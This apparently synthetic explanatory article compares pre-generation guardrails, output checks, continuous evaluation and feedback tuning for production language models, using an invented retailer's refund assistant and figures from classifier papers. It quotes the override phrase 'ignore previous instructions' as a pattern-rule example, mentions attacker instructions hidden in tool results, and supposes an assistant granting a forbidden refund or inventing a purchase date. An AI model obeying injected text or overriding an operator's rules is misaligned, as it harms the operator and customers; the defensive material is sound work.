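# Checking language models in production: guardrails before generation and evaluation after it

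## Where a language model's answers can be checked

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Companies build these models into products that answer customers, search internal documents or carry out tasks in other software. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 professionals from late 2025, customer service was the most common use of AI agents (models that can operate other software as well as write), with 26.5% of responses.

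Engineers cannot test a product built on a language model exactly as they test ordinary software, because two customers who type the same question may get different answers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) treat this variability as one reason to keep measuring a system after launch. The operator (the company that runs the product) has to decide whether to look for mistakes by checking the question, the answer, a sample of the previous day's answers, or the model.

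### The path of one request

An invented retailer has a support assistant that gives 100,000 answers a day in a chat window. The assistant must follow the rule that customers get their money back if they ask within 30 days of purchase and not otherwise. One customer asks for a refund on unopened headphones bought 41 days ago, so the correct answer is no.

The message first reaches the retailer's software, which adds the customer's account number and a set of standing instructions called the system prompt. In a step called retrieval, the software then searches the retailer's files for relevant material, in this case the refund page and the order record, and pastes both into the text that the model will read.

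The model then writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. Before the draw, the software divides every token's score by a setting called temperature. A lower temperature makes the most likely token more likely to be drawn, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. In an example with three candidate words from Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, the most likely word has an 86.7% chance at a temperature of 0.5, 66.5% at 1 and 50.6% at 2.

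Operators cannot always use the temperature setting to make answers steadier. According to Real Python, a tutorial site for programmers, Anthropic's developer interface rejects any value except 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, and even a temperature of zero, on models that still accept it, does not make results fully repeatable. In the headphones example, most of the draws hardly matter, but the one that leads to "you can" or "you cannot" does, because the model computes every later token from text that includes it.

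The finished answer appears in the chat window. If the assistant can take actions, the model may also produce a tool call, a structured text request for the payment system to issue the refund. Finally, the software stores a trace, a record of the request containing the prompt, the retrieved documents, any tool calls, the answer, and the version numbers of the model and the software around it.

### Where each control acts

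The retailer can place a control at four points on this path.

| Control | When it acts | What it covers | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-generation guardrail | Before the model starts to answer | Every request | The payment tool stays locked for orders older than 30 days |
| Output check | During or after writing, before the customer sees the answer | Every answer | Software compares any promised refund with the order date and replaces a wrong promise |
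| Continuous evaluation | After the customer has the answer, from stored traces | A regular sample, say 1,000 answers a day | A judge model, meaning a language model that scores another model's answers, compares each one with the refund page |
| Feedback-based tuning | Days or weeks later | All later answers | Engineers rewrite the prompt, or retrain the model, using answers that staff have corrected |

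A pre-generation guardrail can be a filter that refuses certain messages or a limit on what the model may access. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for products that run on small language models, divides a request into four decisions: whether to admit it, where to route it, what evidence to fetch and whether to release the answer. Only the last decision concerns the finished text. In the headphones example, a filter on wording doesn't block the customer's request, because the customer asks politely and tells the truth. A lock on the payment tool stops the refund, although it cannot stop the assistant from promising one.

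An output check would have to catch that promise. *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, on hamel.dev, explains that when a check catches a problem, the software can remove part of the answer, refuse to answer or have the model try again. But many chat products show the words as the model produces them. OpenAI's library of checks lets developers either stream the answer while the checks run, which is faster, or validate the whole answer before showing it. If the answer is streamed, the customer may have read "yes, we will refund you" before the check finishes.

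Tool calls need to be handled separately. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of cancelling an order. The model writes the call, but the software records a request for approval instead of carrying it out. A person approves or rejects the request, and the run then resumes where it stopped. The retailer could handle refunds in the same way, with the check coming after generation but before any money moves.

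Continuous evaluation comes too late to help the customer with the headphones. *Guardrails overview*, from the monitoring software company Comet, describes it as running on logged traces at whatever sampling rate the operator chooses, without adding delay or altering the response. It gives the retailer a failure rate. If 12 of the 1,000 sampled answers grant a late refund, roughly 1,200 of the day's 100,000 answers probably do too, and the retailer can check whether that number rises next week. The retailer can also use the scored traces for tuning.

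### Two terms that mislead

A pre-generation guardrail operates after release, when the retailer has opened the assistant to customers. It checks 100,000 real requests a day, each before the model answers. Before release, engineers try the assistant on prepared questions. Rao and colleagues point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the ways people use a live system. That limitation is therefore not an argument against pre-generation guardrails.

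The term "guardrail" can also mislead, because it often covers output checks too. OpenAI uses it for automatic checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls. hamel.dev uses it only for checks, on the request or the answer, that run in the live path and can hold back a response, and uses "evaluator" for scoring done afterwards.

Even an "input guardrail" may not act before generation. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for its agent-building software, input guardrails start alongside the model by default to save time, so the model may already have used tokens or run tools when the check detects a problem. Developers must choose the blocking setting for the check to finish first. Input guardrails also run only on the first agent in a chain, so if the retailer's first agent hands refund questions to a second one, no guardrail of this kind checks the second agent's input. Readers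 can therefore learn little from a company's claim that its "guardrails" stopped a certain number of failures unless they know where on the path the guardrails ran.

### What can go wrong, and how to score a check

A policy violation is an answer or action that breaks a rule of the operator, the model's developer or the law. For example, if the assistant grants the 41-day refund "as a gesture of goodwill", it breaks the retailer's rule even though it says nothing false.

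A hallucination is a false statement, or one unsupported by the sources the model was working from, that the assistant presents as fact. For example, the assistant might tell the customer that the headphones run for 30 hours on one charge when the product page gives 18. This misinforms the customer without breaking a refund rule. An answer can also do both, as when the assistant invents a 60-day refund period and then approves the refund under it.

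*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists these two failures separately among fifteen, partly for a practical reason. An answer that breaks a business rule can be well formed and follow the prompt's instructions, so the surrounding software raises no error. Hallucinations can also go undetected when another program, rather than a person, receives the text. If the assistant generates a false purchase date and the payment system accepts it, the refund goes through and every log entry looks normal.

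Drift is a change over time in the requests, the answers or their correctness, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the retailer might see questions about gifts rise from 2% to 15% of requests after Christmas. The person asking did not buy the item and may not know the purchase date, so the assistant gets these questions wrong more often than others. This drift happens without any change to the model or the prompt. Engineers call a loss of quality a regression when a change to the model, prompt, software or data causes it.

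Three measures describe how well a check finds such failures. Recall is the share of real violations that the check flags, such as the share of answers wrongly granting a late refund. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real violations, which matters to the employee who reviews them. When violations are rare, a check can have a low false positive rate and still produce mostly false alarms.

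How much weight each measure deserves depends on the subject and on where the check runs. A false alarm in continuous evaluation wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, but one in an output check withholds a correct answer from a customer. For this reason, according to hamel.dev, teams treat false positives in live checks as product bugs. Hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* gives medical advice as an example where a missed failure may do more harm than a blocked good answer, and creative writing as an example where the reverse may hold.

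### Three views of where to put the effort

Some engineers would prevent the failure before generation, because a model cannot mislead anyone with text it never wrote or pay out money through a tool it cannot access. They would have the retailer focus on controlling which requests reach the model, which documents it receives and which actions it can take. They would use ordinary code for these controls wherever possible, because it gives the same result every time.

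Others would check the model's answer, because the same harmless request can produce a correct refusal one time and a forbidden refund the next. Some of them want every answer checked before the customer sees it. Others would score a sample afterwards, because a thorough judge model is slow and makes mistakes too. hamel.dev advises almost never putting a judge model in the live path, but allows that the right balance may vary by product.

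The remaining view is that the operator should change the model. A filter or a check leaves the source of the error in place, so a model that misreads the refund rule today will misread it tomorrow. Ratings, corrections and judge scores from real use show where the model goes wrong, and engineers can use them to retrain it or rewrite its prompt. The best-known training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls the method well established but warns that the feedback can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically flawed.

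Most operators combine these approaches. Bengio and colleagues call the general strategy defence in depth. It puts safeguards in training, in the product and in monitoring after release, so that one layer may catch what another misses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records growing use of systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors. The benefit depends on the layers having different weaknesses. For example, if the retailer's output check uses the same outdated refund page as the assistant, it will approve the assistant's mistake.

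Teams that run agents also mix these methods, and many avoid retraining. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked teams with agents in live or pilot use how they evaluate them. Of the 31 that answered, 74% had people verify outputs, 52% used judge models and 42% used fixed rules; 39% combined judge models with human review. In 14 of the 20 deployments that the researchers studied through interviews, the team had not retrained the model. Teams said retraining takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when the underlying model changes.

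LangChain, which sells tools for this work, found that 89% of respondents' organisations kept some record of what their agents did, while 37.3% scored live answers. Among those with agents already in production, 44.8% scored live answers. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports from a survey of 1,048 people that human approvals and limits on permissions are the leading controls on agents. The write-up of that survey, Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), adds that most respondents adapt a model's behaviour by updating their prompts. These surveys drew on people who chose to respond, and they measured how many teams use each method, not how many failures it stops.

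The dispute is over which control to rely on when their results conflict, and where to spend time and money. The retailer could spend its next month of engineering on tighter limits for the payment tool, a judge model that reads all 100,000 answers a day, or a few thousand corrected traces for tuning. It can do some of each, but it has to decide which one to trust to stop the 41-day refund.

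## The case for screening requests before the model answers

If the payment system rejects every refund on an order older than 30 days, the retailer does not have to rely on the assistant to handle the headphones correctly. The assistant may misread the refund page or give in to a persuasive customer, but the refund will not go through. Engineers who favour pre-generation guardrails want to rule out as many failures as they can in this way.

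If a guardrail blocks a request before the model answers, the model makes no false promise and the operator doesn't pay for an answer. Screening first matters most when the model can take actions, because the retailer can correct a wrong sentence with an apology but may never recover a payment or a deleted record.

Fixed rules also behave predictably. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, which explains a product AWS sells, makes this argument. Nobody can know a language model's decisions in advance, so the article advises operators to treat the model as untrusted and put the rules in the software that carries out the model's tool calls. An auditor can then check the rules without studying the model.

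### Pattern rules

The simplest guardrail blocks any message that contains certain text, such as "ignore previous instructions". It takes almost no compute, but it catches only the wordings on its list. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), which describes a design for AI that processes security logs, therefore blocks any line that matches a pattern rule but never treats the lack of a match as proof that a line is safe.

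In the same work, a language model on its own recognised 25% of 200 attacks. With an extra screening step, whose prompt mentioned disguised text, the system caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless log line, a false positive rate of 0.1%. But each message that passed needed three model calls in a row, which raised the median time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, longer than most customers would wait in a chat window.

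Sensitive words also appear in innocent questions. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. A classifier with no training for the task flagged 85 of 238 (35.7%) legitimate legal questions of this kind.

### Classifiers trained on requests

A request classifier is a model trained to label requests as acceptable or not. It is usually much smaller than the model that writes the answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all screen live traffic with classifiers or similar detectors, according to *Exstill* (2026).

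*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that the company Astroware released in July 2026, in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its developers began with what they call a constitution, a set of rules about which requests to block and which similar ones to allow. They divided its 46 policies, 29 on harmful topics and 17 on ordinary ones such as programming, into 2,940 subcategories. For arson, it lists words that arsonists and investigators both use, such as "accelerant", and the legitimate uses that a classifier could most easily confuse with arson, such as fire investigation.

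Language models then wrote training requests from the constitution. For each harmful subcategory, they wrote pairs of requests that shared a topic and much of their vocabulary, but one sought help doing harm and the other had a legitimate purpose, such as journalism or legal research. A classifier that reacts to the word "accelerant" gets one request in the pair wrong, so training pushes it to classify requests by intent. The developers also put both kinds of request into the same disguises, such as role play, so that a disguise alone would not predict the label. The final collection held 1.26 million requests in English and 46 other languages, and 35% of them were harmful.

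The trained model judges a new request by computing probabilities for the words "safe" and "unsafe". The code published with Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B* compares these probabilities directly instead of drawing a word at random, and labels the request unsafe when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.50.

The developers tested both versions on seven public sets of requests. They report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so a classifier scores well only if both are high. The small version averaged 90.9 out of 100 and the large one 92.1, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open model, which has 7 billion parameters. False positive rates were much higher in a separate multilingual test.

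| Test | False positives, small | False positives, large | Missed harmful requests, small | Missed harmful requests, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven public sets | 4.3% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| Multilingual test, English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Multilingual test, Indic languages | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Multilingual test, Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |

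Elsewhere the paper gives the large version a false positive rate of 3.5% on the public sets, and Astroware could not reconcile the two figures. The difference between the two English results matters more, because it shows that an operator has to measure the rate on its own customers' messages. The small version wrongly flagged about five times as many acceptable requests on one English test as on the other. The developers attribute the false positives in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to limited training data. A retailer using HaloGuard at this setting could turn away most customers who write in those languages.

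The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's apparent errors. They concluded that 77% of the "harmful" requests it had missed were acceptable, such as a request for a joke about men, and revised the small version's miss rate down to 3.1%. They judged the requests by their own constitution, so the lower figure is valid only if one accepts their rules. They still counted 97% of the false positives as real errors.

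HaloGuard's 29 harmful categories include weapons, fraud and privacy violations, but none covers a shop's refund policy, so it would correctly pass the headphones request. *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that a request the guardrail passes can still lead to a harmful answer.

An operator can instead write a classifier's rules for one product. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to screen both requests and answers for its customer-facing agents. A language model examines an agent's code, tools and prompt and drafts a list of the tasks the agent should handle. A classifier then receives this list with each message and outputs a single token, allow or block.

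The researchers compared this list of permitted tasks with a list of forbidden ones, using messages for four kinds of assistant, including a banking one and a travel one. The permitted list, after one revision, caught 97.0% of attacks, and the forbidden list caught 87.2%. For harmless messages outside the assistant's job, the permitted list caught 93.5% and the forbidden list only 14.5%, since nobody can write down every subject a travel assistant should avoid. The comparison somewhat favours the permitted list, because the researchers also used it to label the test messages. Pal and colleagues report that in production the system wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should stop. In a speed test, 90% of classifier calls finished within about 61 milliseconds.

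### Limits on documents and tools

A classifier can misjudge a message, so supporters of screening also limit what the model can do after a message gets through. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a gateway sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no rule permits. Operators write the rules outside the agent's code, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) notes that this lets security and compliance teams define them without modifying the agent.

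In AWS's example of an online shop, one rule permits refunds under $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. If the two conflict, the prohibition takes precedence, regardless of which rule the software checks first. The retailer would set the limit at 30 days instead of 90, so the gateway would reject the headphone refund on day 41.

Before the model starts, the gateway removes any tools that the rules would always deny, so they aren't on the list the model receives. For a tool that the rules allow only sometimes, such as the refund tool, the gateway has to act after generation, once the model has written a call.

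A fixed rule is also only as reliable as the facts it receives. In the refund example, the model writes the order date into the tool call. If it writes a false date, the rule will compare that date with today's and approve the refund. The retailer can prevent this by having the payment system look up the date in the order record. AWS's discount example is safer because the customer's membership level comes from the login system, where the model cannot change it.

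The retailer can limit which documents the assistant receives in the same way. If the retrieval software takes the account number from the login and fetches only that customer's orders, the assistant has no other customer's address to reveal. When an agent works on a person's own computer, the operator has to check which tools each limit covers. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the operating system can confine the commands the agent runs, but this barrier does not cover its built-in file-reading tool. Administrators need a separate rule to keep that tool out of a folder.

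### Formats enforced token by token

Some requests need an answer that another program can use, such as a refund form with a purchase date and an amount. Operators often ask for JSON, a standard text format that puts labelled values between braces. The operator specifies the format in advance, and software enforces it while the model writes.

Before each draw, software that tracks the text so far works out which tokens could legally come next and sets the score of all the others to minus infinity. If z is a token's score after the temperature setting, and m is 1 for a legal token and 0 for an illegal one, the probability of token i becomes:

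p(i) = m(i) · exp(z(i)) / Σ m(j) · exp(z(j))

The sum runs over all tokens j, so illegal tokens have probability zero and the legal ones share all the probability in their original proportions. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a JSON answer that so far contains only an opening brace, which must be followed by a quotation mark or a closing brace. Suppose the model gives the quotation mark 60%, the closing brace 10% and the word "Sure" 30%. The software removes "Sure", and the other two rise to 85.7% and 14.3%.

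Constrained decoding works much better than asking for the format in the prompt, because tokens that would break the format get a probability of zero and can't be chosen. In *Structured outputs*, Anthropic promises developers that answers and tool inputs will always fit the required structure. Constrained decoding need not slow the model much either. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached speeds close to those of unconstrained generation.

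The guarantee covers only the form of the answer. Suppose the customer writes on 5 December 2026 about headphones bought on 25 October. The required format is year, month and day, so both 2026-10-25 and 2026-11-20 fit. After the characters "2026-1", the software must allow both 0 and 1, so the choice between October and November depends on the model's own probabilities. A stricter format that accepted only dates from the past 30 days would prevent the model from writing the true date.

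*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models produce valid output with how often that output is correct. Each of 21 models received a text, a question and a required JSON structure. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, produced valid output 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of individual values exactly right, and every value right in only 46.9% of records. Some of these errors would be harmless, since the scoring gave no credit for "United States" in place of "American", but others, such as a wrong purchase date, would do harm.

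Enforced formats also have practical limits. According to AWS documentation, format enforcement in Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models, does not support minimum or maximum numbers, so the retailer could not use it to cap a refund at $200. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that in systems where the model marks tool calls with tags that are not JSON, enforcing a JSON format prevents the model from writing those tags. In such a system, the retailer's assistant could fill in the refund form but not look up the order.

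### Instructions in a prompt

Many operators write rules such as "never refund an order older than 30 days" in the system prompt. Defenders of pre-generation guardrails do not count this as a guardrail, because compliance still depends on the model. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code. Instructions that developers write in a file named CLAUDE.md influence which actions the model attempts, while separate permission rules determine which actions the software allows.

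Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how often written security rules match a documented control in Claude Code. A language model extracted 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files and compared each with the documented controls. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers. Only 4.4% of the rules (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%) matched a control that covered the whole rule. Under looser standards, 14% to 17% had a match.

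A permission rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. No built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls can recognise a command or a file location but cannot detect whether a file contains a password. They also cannot enforce conditions. If a developer wants the agent to publish a software package only when making a release, they can block the publishing command or require approval for it, but the control will then apply every time. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" because all these rules look alike in it and the developer gets no signal about which ones are enforced.

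The study did not test whether agents broke the rules or count checks that developers had added with their own code, and it missed about a third of the security rules in the files. Still, it supports the defenders' warning that a written instruction can give false confidence. It also exposes a weakness in their position, because the product's fixed controls could not express most of the rules these developers wanted. The refund rule is among the easier ones, since it compares two dates.

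### Refused customers and upkeep

Guardrails refuse some legitimate requests, which is the drawback their defenders admit most readily. Suppose 200 of the retailer's 100,000 daily requests are harmful, and the small version of HaloGuard performs as it did on the seven public sets. It would stop 181 of the 200 and refuse about 4,290 acceptable requests, so 96% of its refusals would be mistakes. The real number of mistaken refusals would probably be lower, because those test sets contain many borderline requests, while most questions about headphones are clearly acceptable. At the rate Uber reports, the retailer would wrongly refuse fewer than 1,000 customers a day.

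Some refusals come from the design of the guardrail. Uber's system rejects prompts that exceed its length limit, 2.1% of the total, before they reach the classifier. In tests it also blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a proper request with an improper one, so a customer who asks about a parcel and adds an unrelated question may get no help with either. Smaller classifiers can refuse more legitimate requests, and the smallest model that Pal and colleagues tried approved only 49% to 67% of them.

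The rules also need constant work, because products, customers and attacks change. At Uber, each revised list must pass tests on examples that were not used to write it, and then a human review. Next, it runs in shadow mode, judging live messages without affecting anyone, before it starts blocking messages in a limited share of traffic. Rules can also conflict as they accumulate. AWS describes one rule that permits refunds under $100 for gold-level customers and another that forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Because prohibitions override permissions, gold customers get no refunds at all. AWS's software can detect such conflicts, but someone still has to decide which rule the shop intended.

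Defenders reply that a classifier like HaloGuard produces a probability, so an operator can set the blocking threshold for each use. The retailer could block questions about weapons at 0.3 and everything else at 0.9, and send uncertain cases to a larger model or an employee instead of refusing them. Astroware applies a threshold of 0.50 to every category by default, but publishes the probabilities so that operators can choose their own thresholds.

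Raising the threshold reduces false refusals but lets more harmful requests through, so it suits a shop that can tolerate missing some of them. Fixed rules can also cause false refusals, but they have no threshold to adjust. If a courier delivers the headphones 35 days after purchase, the customer is refused under the 30-day rule, even though most shop staff would want to help. The retailer can write an exception for late deliveries, but the payment system will then also need a reliable delivery date.

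## The case for checking each answer before the user sees it

When a customer asks a shop's language model a polite question about headphones, a filter on requests lets the question through. Any false statement or forbidden promise first appears in the answer, so engineers who favour output checks would have software compare the answer with the shop's records before the customer reads it.

The same argument applies to more dangerous subjects. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is, which the model answers with several ordinary paragraphs followed by instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The paper adds that a model also reads text the user never wrote, such as web pages and tool results, which may contain an attacker's instructions. A filter that examines only the user's message will miss the attacker's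 instructions.

### How often models guess

Harmless questions also lead to false answers when a model does not know something and guesses. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, measures this with factual questions from business, law, health and other fields. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as:

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

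The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know, counting only the questions it did not get right. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, gives 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

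A rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers were false. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, which is the correct percentage minus the incorrect one, is 67. It therefore gets about 12% of all questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% correctly but gets only 4% or 5% wrong, so it may be the better choice for an operator whose main worry is false statements.

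Companies also use the same name for different measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later, while Artificial Analysis found a rate of 50% for the same model. None of these figures predicts how often the retailer's assistant will be wrong. Artificial Analysis tests what a model can recall, whereas the assistant receives the refund page with the question.

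Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that models habitually guess because most tests reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, which reinforces overconfidence during training. Supporters of output checks conclude that an operator should not take a confident answer on trust, even from one of the best models.

### Checks in ordinary code

The output check that needs the least computing power is a short program. It can compare every price in the answer with the order record, confirm that a tracking number exists, or block an answer that contains another customer's email address. To find payment card numbers, it looks for 16 digits and then applies a checksum. It doubles every second digit, starting with the first, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. For a valid card number, the total is a multiple of 10. About nine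 in ten random 16-digit numbers fail this test, so the program avoids mistaking most 16-digit parcel numbers for card numbers.

Checking the refund rule requires only a comparison of dates, but recognising that the assistant has promised a refund is harder. A program can search for "refund approved", but it will miss "the money will be back on your card by Friday". The retailer could make the model fill in a separate field, "refund granted: yes or no", and have the program check that. But the customer sees only the message, and the field may not match it.

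### Classifiers trained on answers

A trained output classifier can recognise meaning that a list of phrases misses. HaloGuard 2.0, which Astroware released in November 2026, is the counterpart of the company's request classifier, HaloGuard 1.0. It has 0.8 billion parameters and uses the same 46 policies. After each token of an answer, it computes the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It flags the answer if that probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. The higher threshold is meant to catch short answers that comply with a harmful request at once, and the lower one is meant to catch answers that become harmful gradually.

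The first version of the classifier had a serious flaw. Its developers had trained it on 478,532 answers, and 97.8% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token, so it could do well in training by judging the question and ignoring the answer. To test for this, the developers prepared 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through.

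Astroware's first version was in effect a second request filter placed after the model. It flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and never the safe answer alone. In the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

The developers then wrote 106,043 more answers in pairs with similar wording and length, so that the two answers in each pair differed only in harmful content. They trained a copy of the classifier on these and averaged its parameters with those of the original. On six public tests, the average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912.

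Even so, the released version missed 19.5% of harmful answers across the six tests and flagged 14.3% of acceptable ones. On WildGuardTest, which contains many requests written to trick a model, it missed 30.1% of harmful answers. These figures may somewhat understate the classifier's error rates, because the developers studied its errors on the same six tests when deciding which new training answers to write, although they excluded close copies of the test material.

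Like HaloGuard 1.0, it has no policy on refunds, so a retailer that wanted a classifier that detects refund promises would have to train one on its own labelled answers.

### Comparing each claim with the documents

A more expensive check splits an answer into separate claims and looks for evidence for each. Suppose the assistant writes: "You bought these headphones for $89 on 25 October. Our policy gives you 60 days to return them, so you qualify for a refund. Refunds reach your card within five working days."

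A language model first rewrites the answer as a list of claims that each make sense alone. For each claim, the software finds the most relevant passage in the refund page or the order record. Finally, a model labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The customer paid $89 | The order record shows $89 | Supported |
| The customer bought the headphones on 25 October | The order record shows 25 October | Supported |
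| Customers have 60 days to return an item | The refund page gives 30 days | Contradicted |
| This customer qualifies for a refund | The limit is 30 days, and 41 have passed | Contradicted |
| Refunds arrive within five working days | The refund page gives five working days | Supported |

The retailer has to decide how to combine the labels. If the software reports the share of supported claims, this answer scores 60%, but a longer answer with 20 claims and the same two errors scores 90%. The longer answer would mislead a customer just as badly, so rejecting any answer with a contradicted claim is safer.

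The fourth claim is the hardest to check because no single passage shows whether it is true. The checker has to combine the purchase date, today's date and the 30-day limit. A checker that compares the claim with one passage at a time may label it "not mentioned", and an operator who lets claims with that label through will miss the error. Ordinary code does the date calculation more reliably.

This method works less well for policy violations. If the assistant grants the refund "as a gesture of goodwill", the refund page might not contain a sentence that contradicts it. The retailer would then have to give the checker the rule as a question, such as "Does this answer grant a refund after 30 days?"

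Comparing claims takes several model calls. With one call to split each answer into claims and one to check each of its five claims, the retailer would make 600,000 calls a day to check 100,000 answers. Checking all five claims in one call would reduce this to 200,000. Researchers built many hallucination detectors before 2025 but tested them on answers from models that most products have since replaced, so the retailer would have to measure a detector's recall and false positive rate on its own assistant's answers.

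### Generating several answers

The method that takes the most computation needs no documents. The software has the model answer the same question several times and measures whether the answers agree in meaning. If the model is guessing, its answers may differ from one attempt to the next.

The software has to compare meanings because "Sorry, the 30 days have passed" and "We can't refund this order" share almost no words. It puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, a standard measure of disagreement is the entropy:

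H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

The sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the assistant answers the headphones question ten times, refusing the refund in six answers, granting it in three and offering store credit in one. The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The retailer could set a limit of, say, 0.5 and send anything above it to an employee.

This method can miss errors that a model makes consistently. If the refund page in the retailer's files still gives an outdated limit of 60 days, all ten answers may grant the refund, and the entropy will be 0. Generating ten answers also costs about ten times as much as generating one, and comparing them adds to that. An operator might reserve the method for questions where there is no document to check the answer against and a mistake would be serious.

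### Holding the answer back or checking it as it streams

A check has more text to work with if it waits for the whole answer than if it scores the answer as it streams. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifiers, for example, come in one version that reads complete answers and another that reads them token by token. On the six tests used for HaloGuard 2.0, the streaming version's average F1 was 2.5 to 3.1 points lower, depending on model size.

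Newer streaming classifiers have reduced the gap. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, which predicts whether a partial answer is likely to become harmful. For example, the opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing it would be harmful.

To train StreamGuard, the researchers had four language models each write four continuations of each partial answer. A version of Qwen3Guard, an existing safety classifier, scored the sixteen completed answers from 0 to 1, and the average became the target. StreamGuard learned to predict this average directly, so it doesn't have to generate continuations in live use. However, it may also have learned Qwen3Guard's mistakes.

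| Classifier | Parameters | What it reads | Average F1 on the six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | The complete answer | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | Each token as it arrives | 80.4 |
| StreamGuard | 8 billion | Each token as it arrives | 81.9 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | Each token as it arrives | 83.6 |

F1 does not show whether a streaming check stops an answer in time. Of 813 harmful answers, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of the first harmful passage, which was usually a single sentence, stopped 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. A user could therefore read most of a harmful sentence even when the answer counts as stopped on time. Training StreamGuard on the worst of the sixteen continuations instead of the average raised the share stopped on time to 95.1%, but it also raised the false positive rate on harmless answers to alarming questions from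 4.5% to 6.8%.

HaloGuard 2.0 involves a similar compromise. In an earlier round of development, the copy trained on matched pairs caught 72.6% of the harm that began partway through an answer, while the averaged version caught 47.6%. But the averaged version had a higher F1 (81.0 against 76.3), and Astroware chose averaging for the release. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that the user has already received any harmful text that precedes the flag. For the most severe policies, they recommend holding back a short stretch of text. With a model that writes 100 tokens a second, a 30-token buffer would delay the display by 0.3 seconds.

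A streaming check must also keep up with the model. The classifiers that Kavumba and colleagues tested took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than an 8-billion-parameter model took to write each token. HaloGuard 2.0 takes 23.7 milliseconds to score one token from each of 64 answers at once. Its developers divide this by 64 and report 0.37 milliseconds per token. That figure is a good guide to how much computing the check needs, but each answer still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model's writing speed as 103 tokens a second, or about 9.7 milliseconds per token. To keep up, HaloGuard 2.0 would have to score several tokens from each answer in each step.

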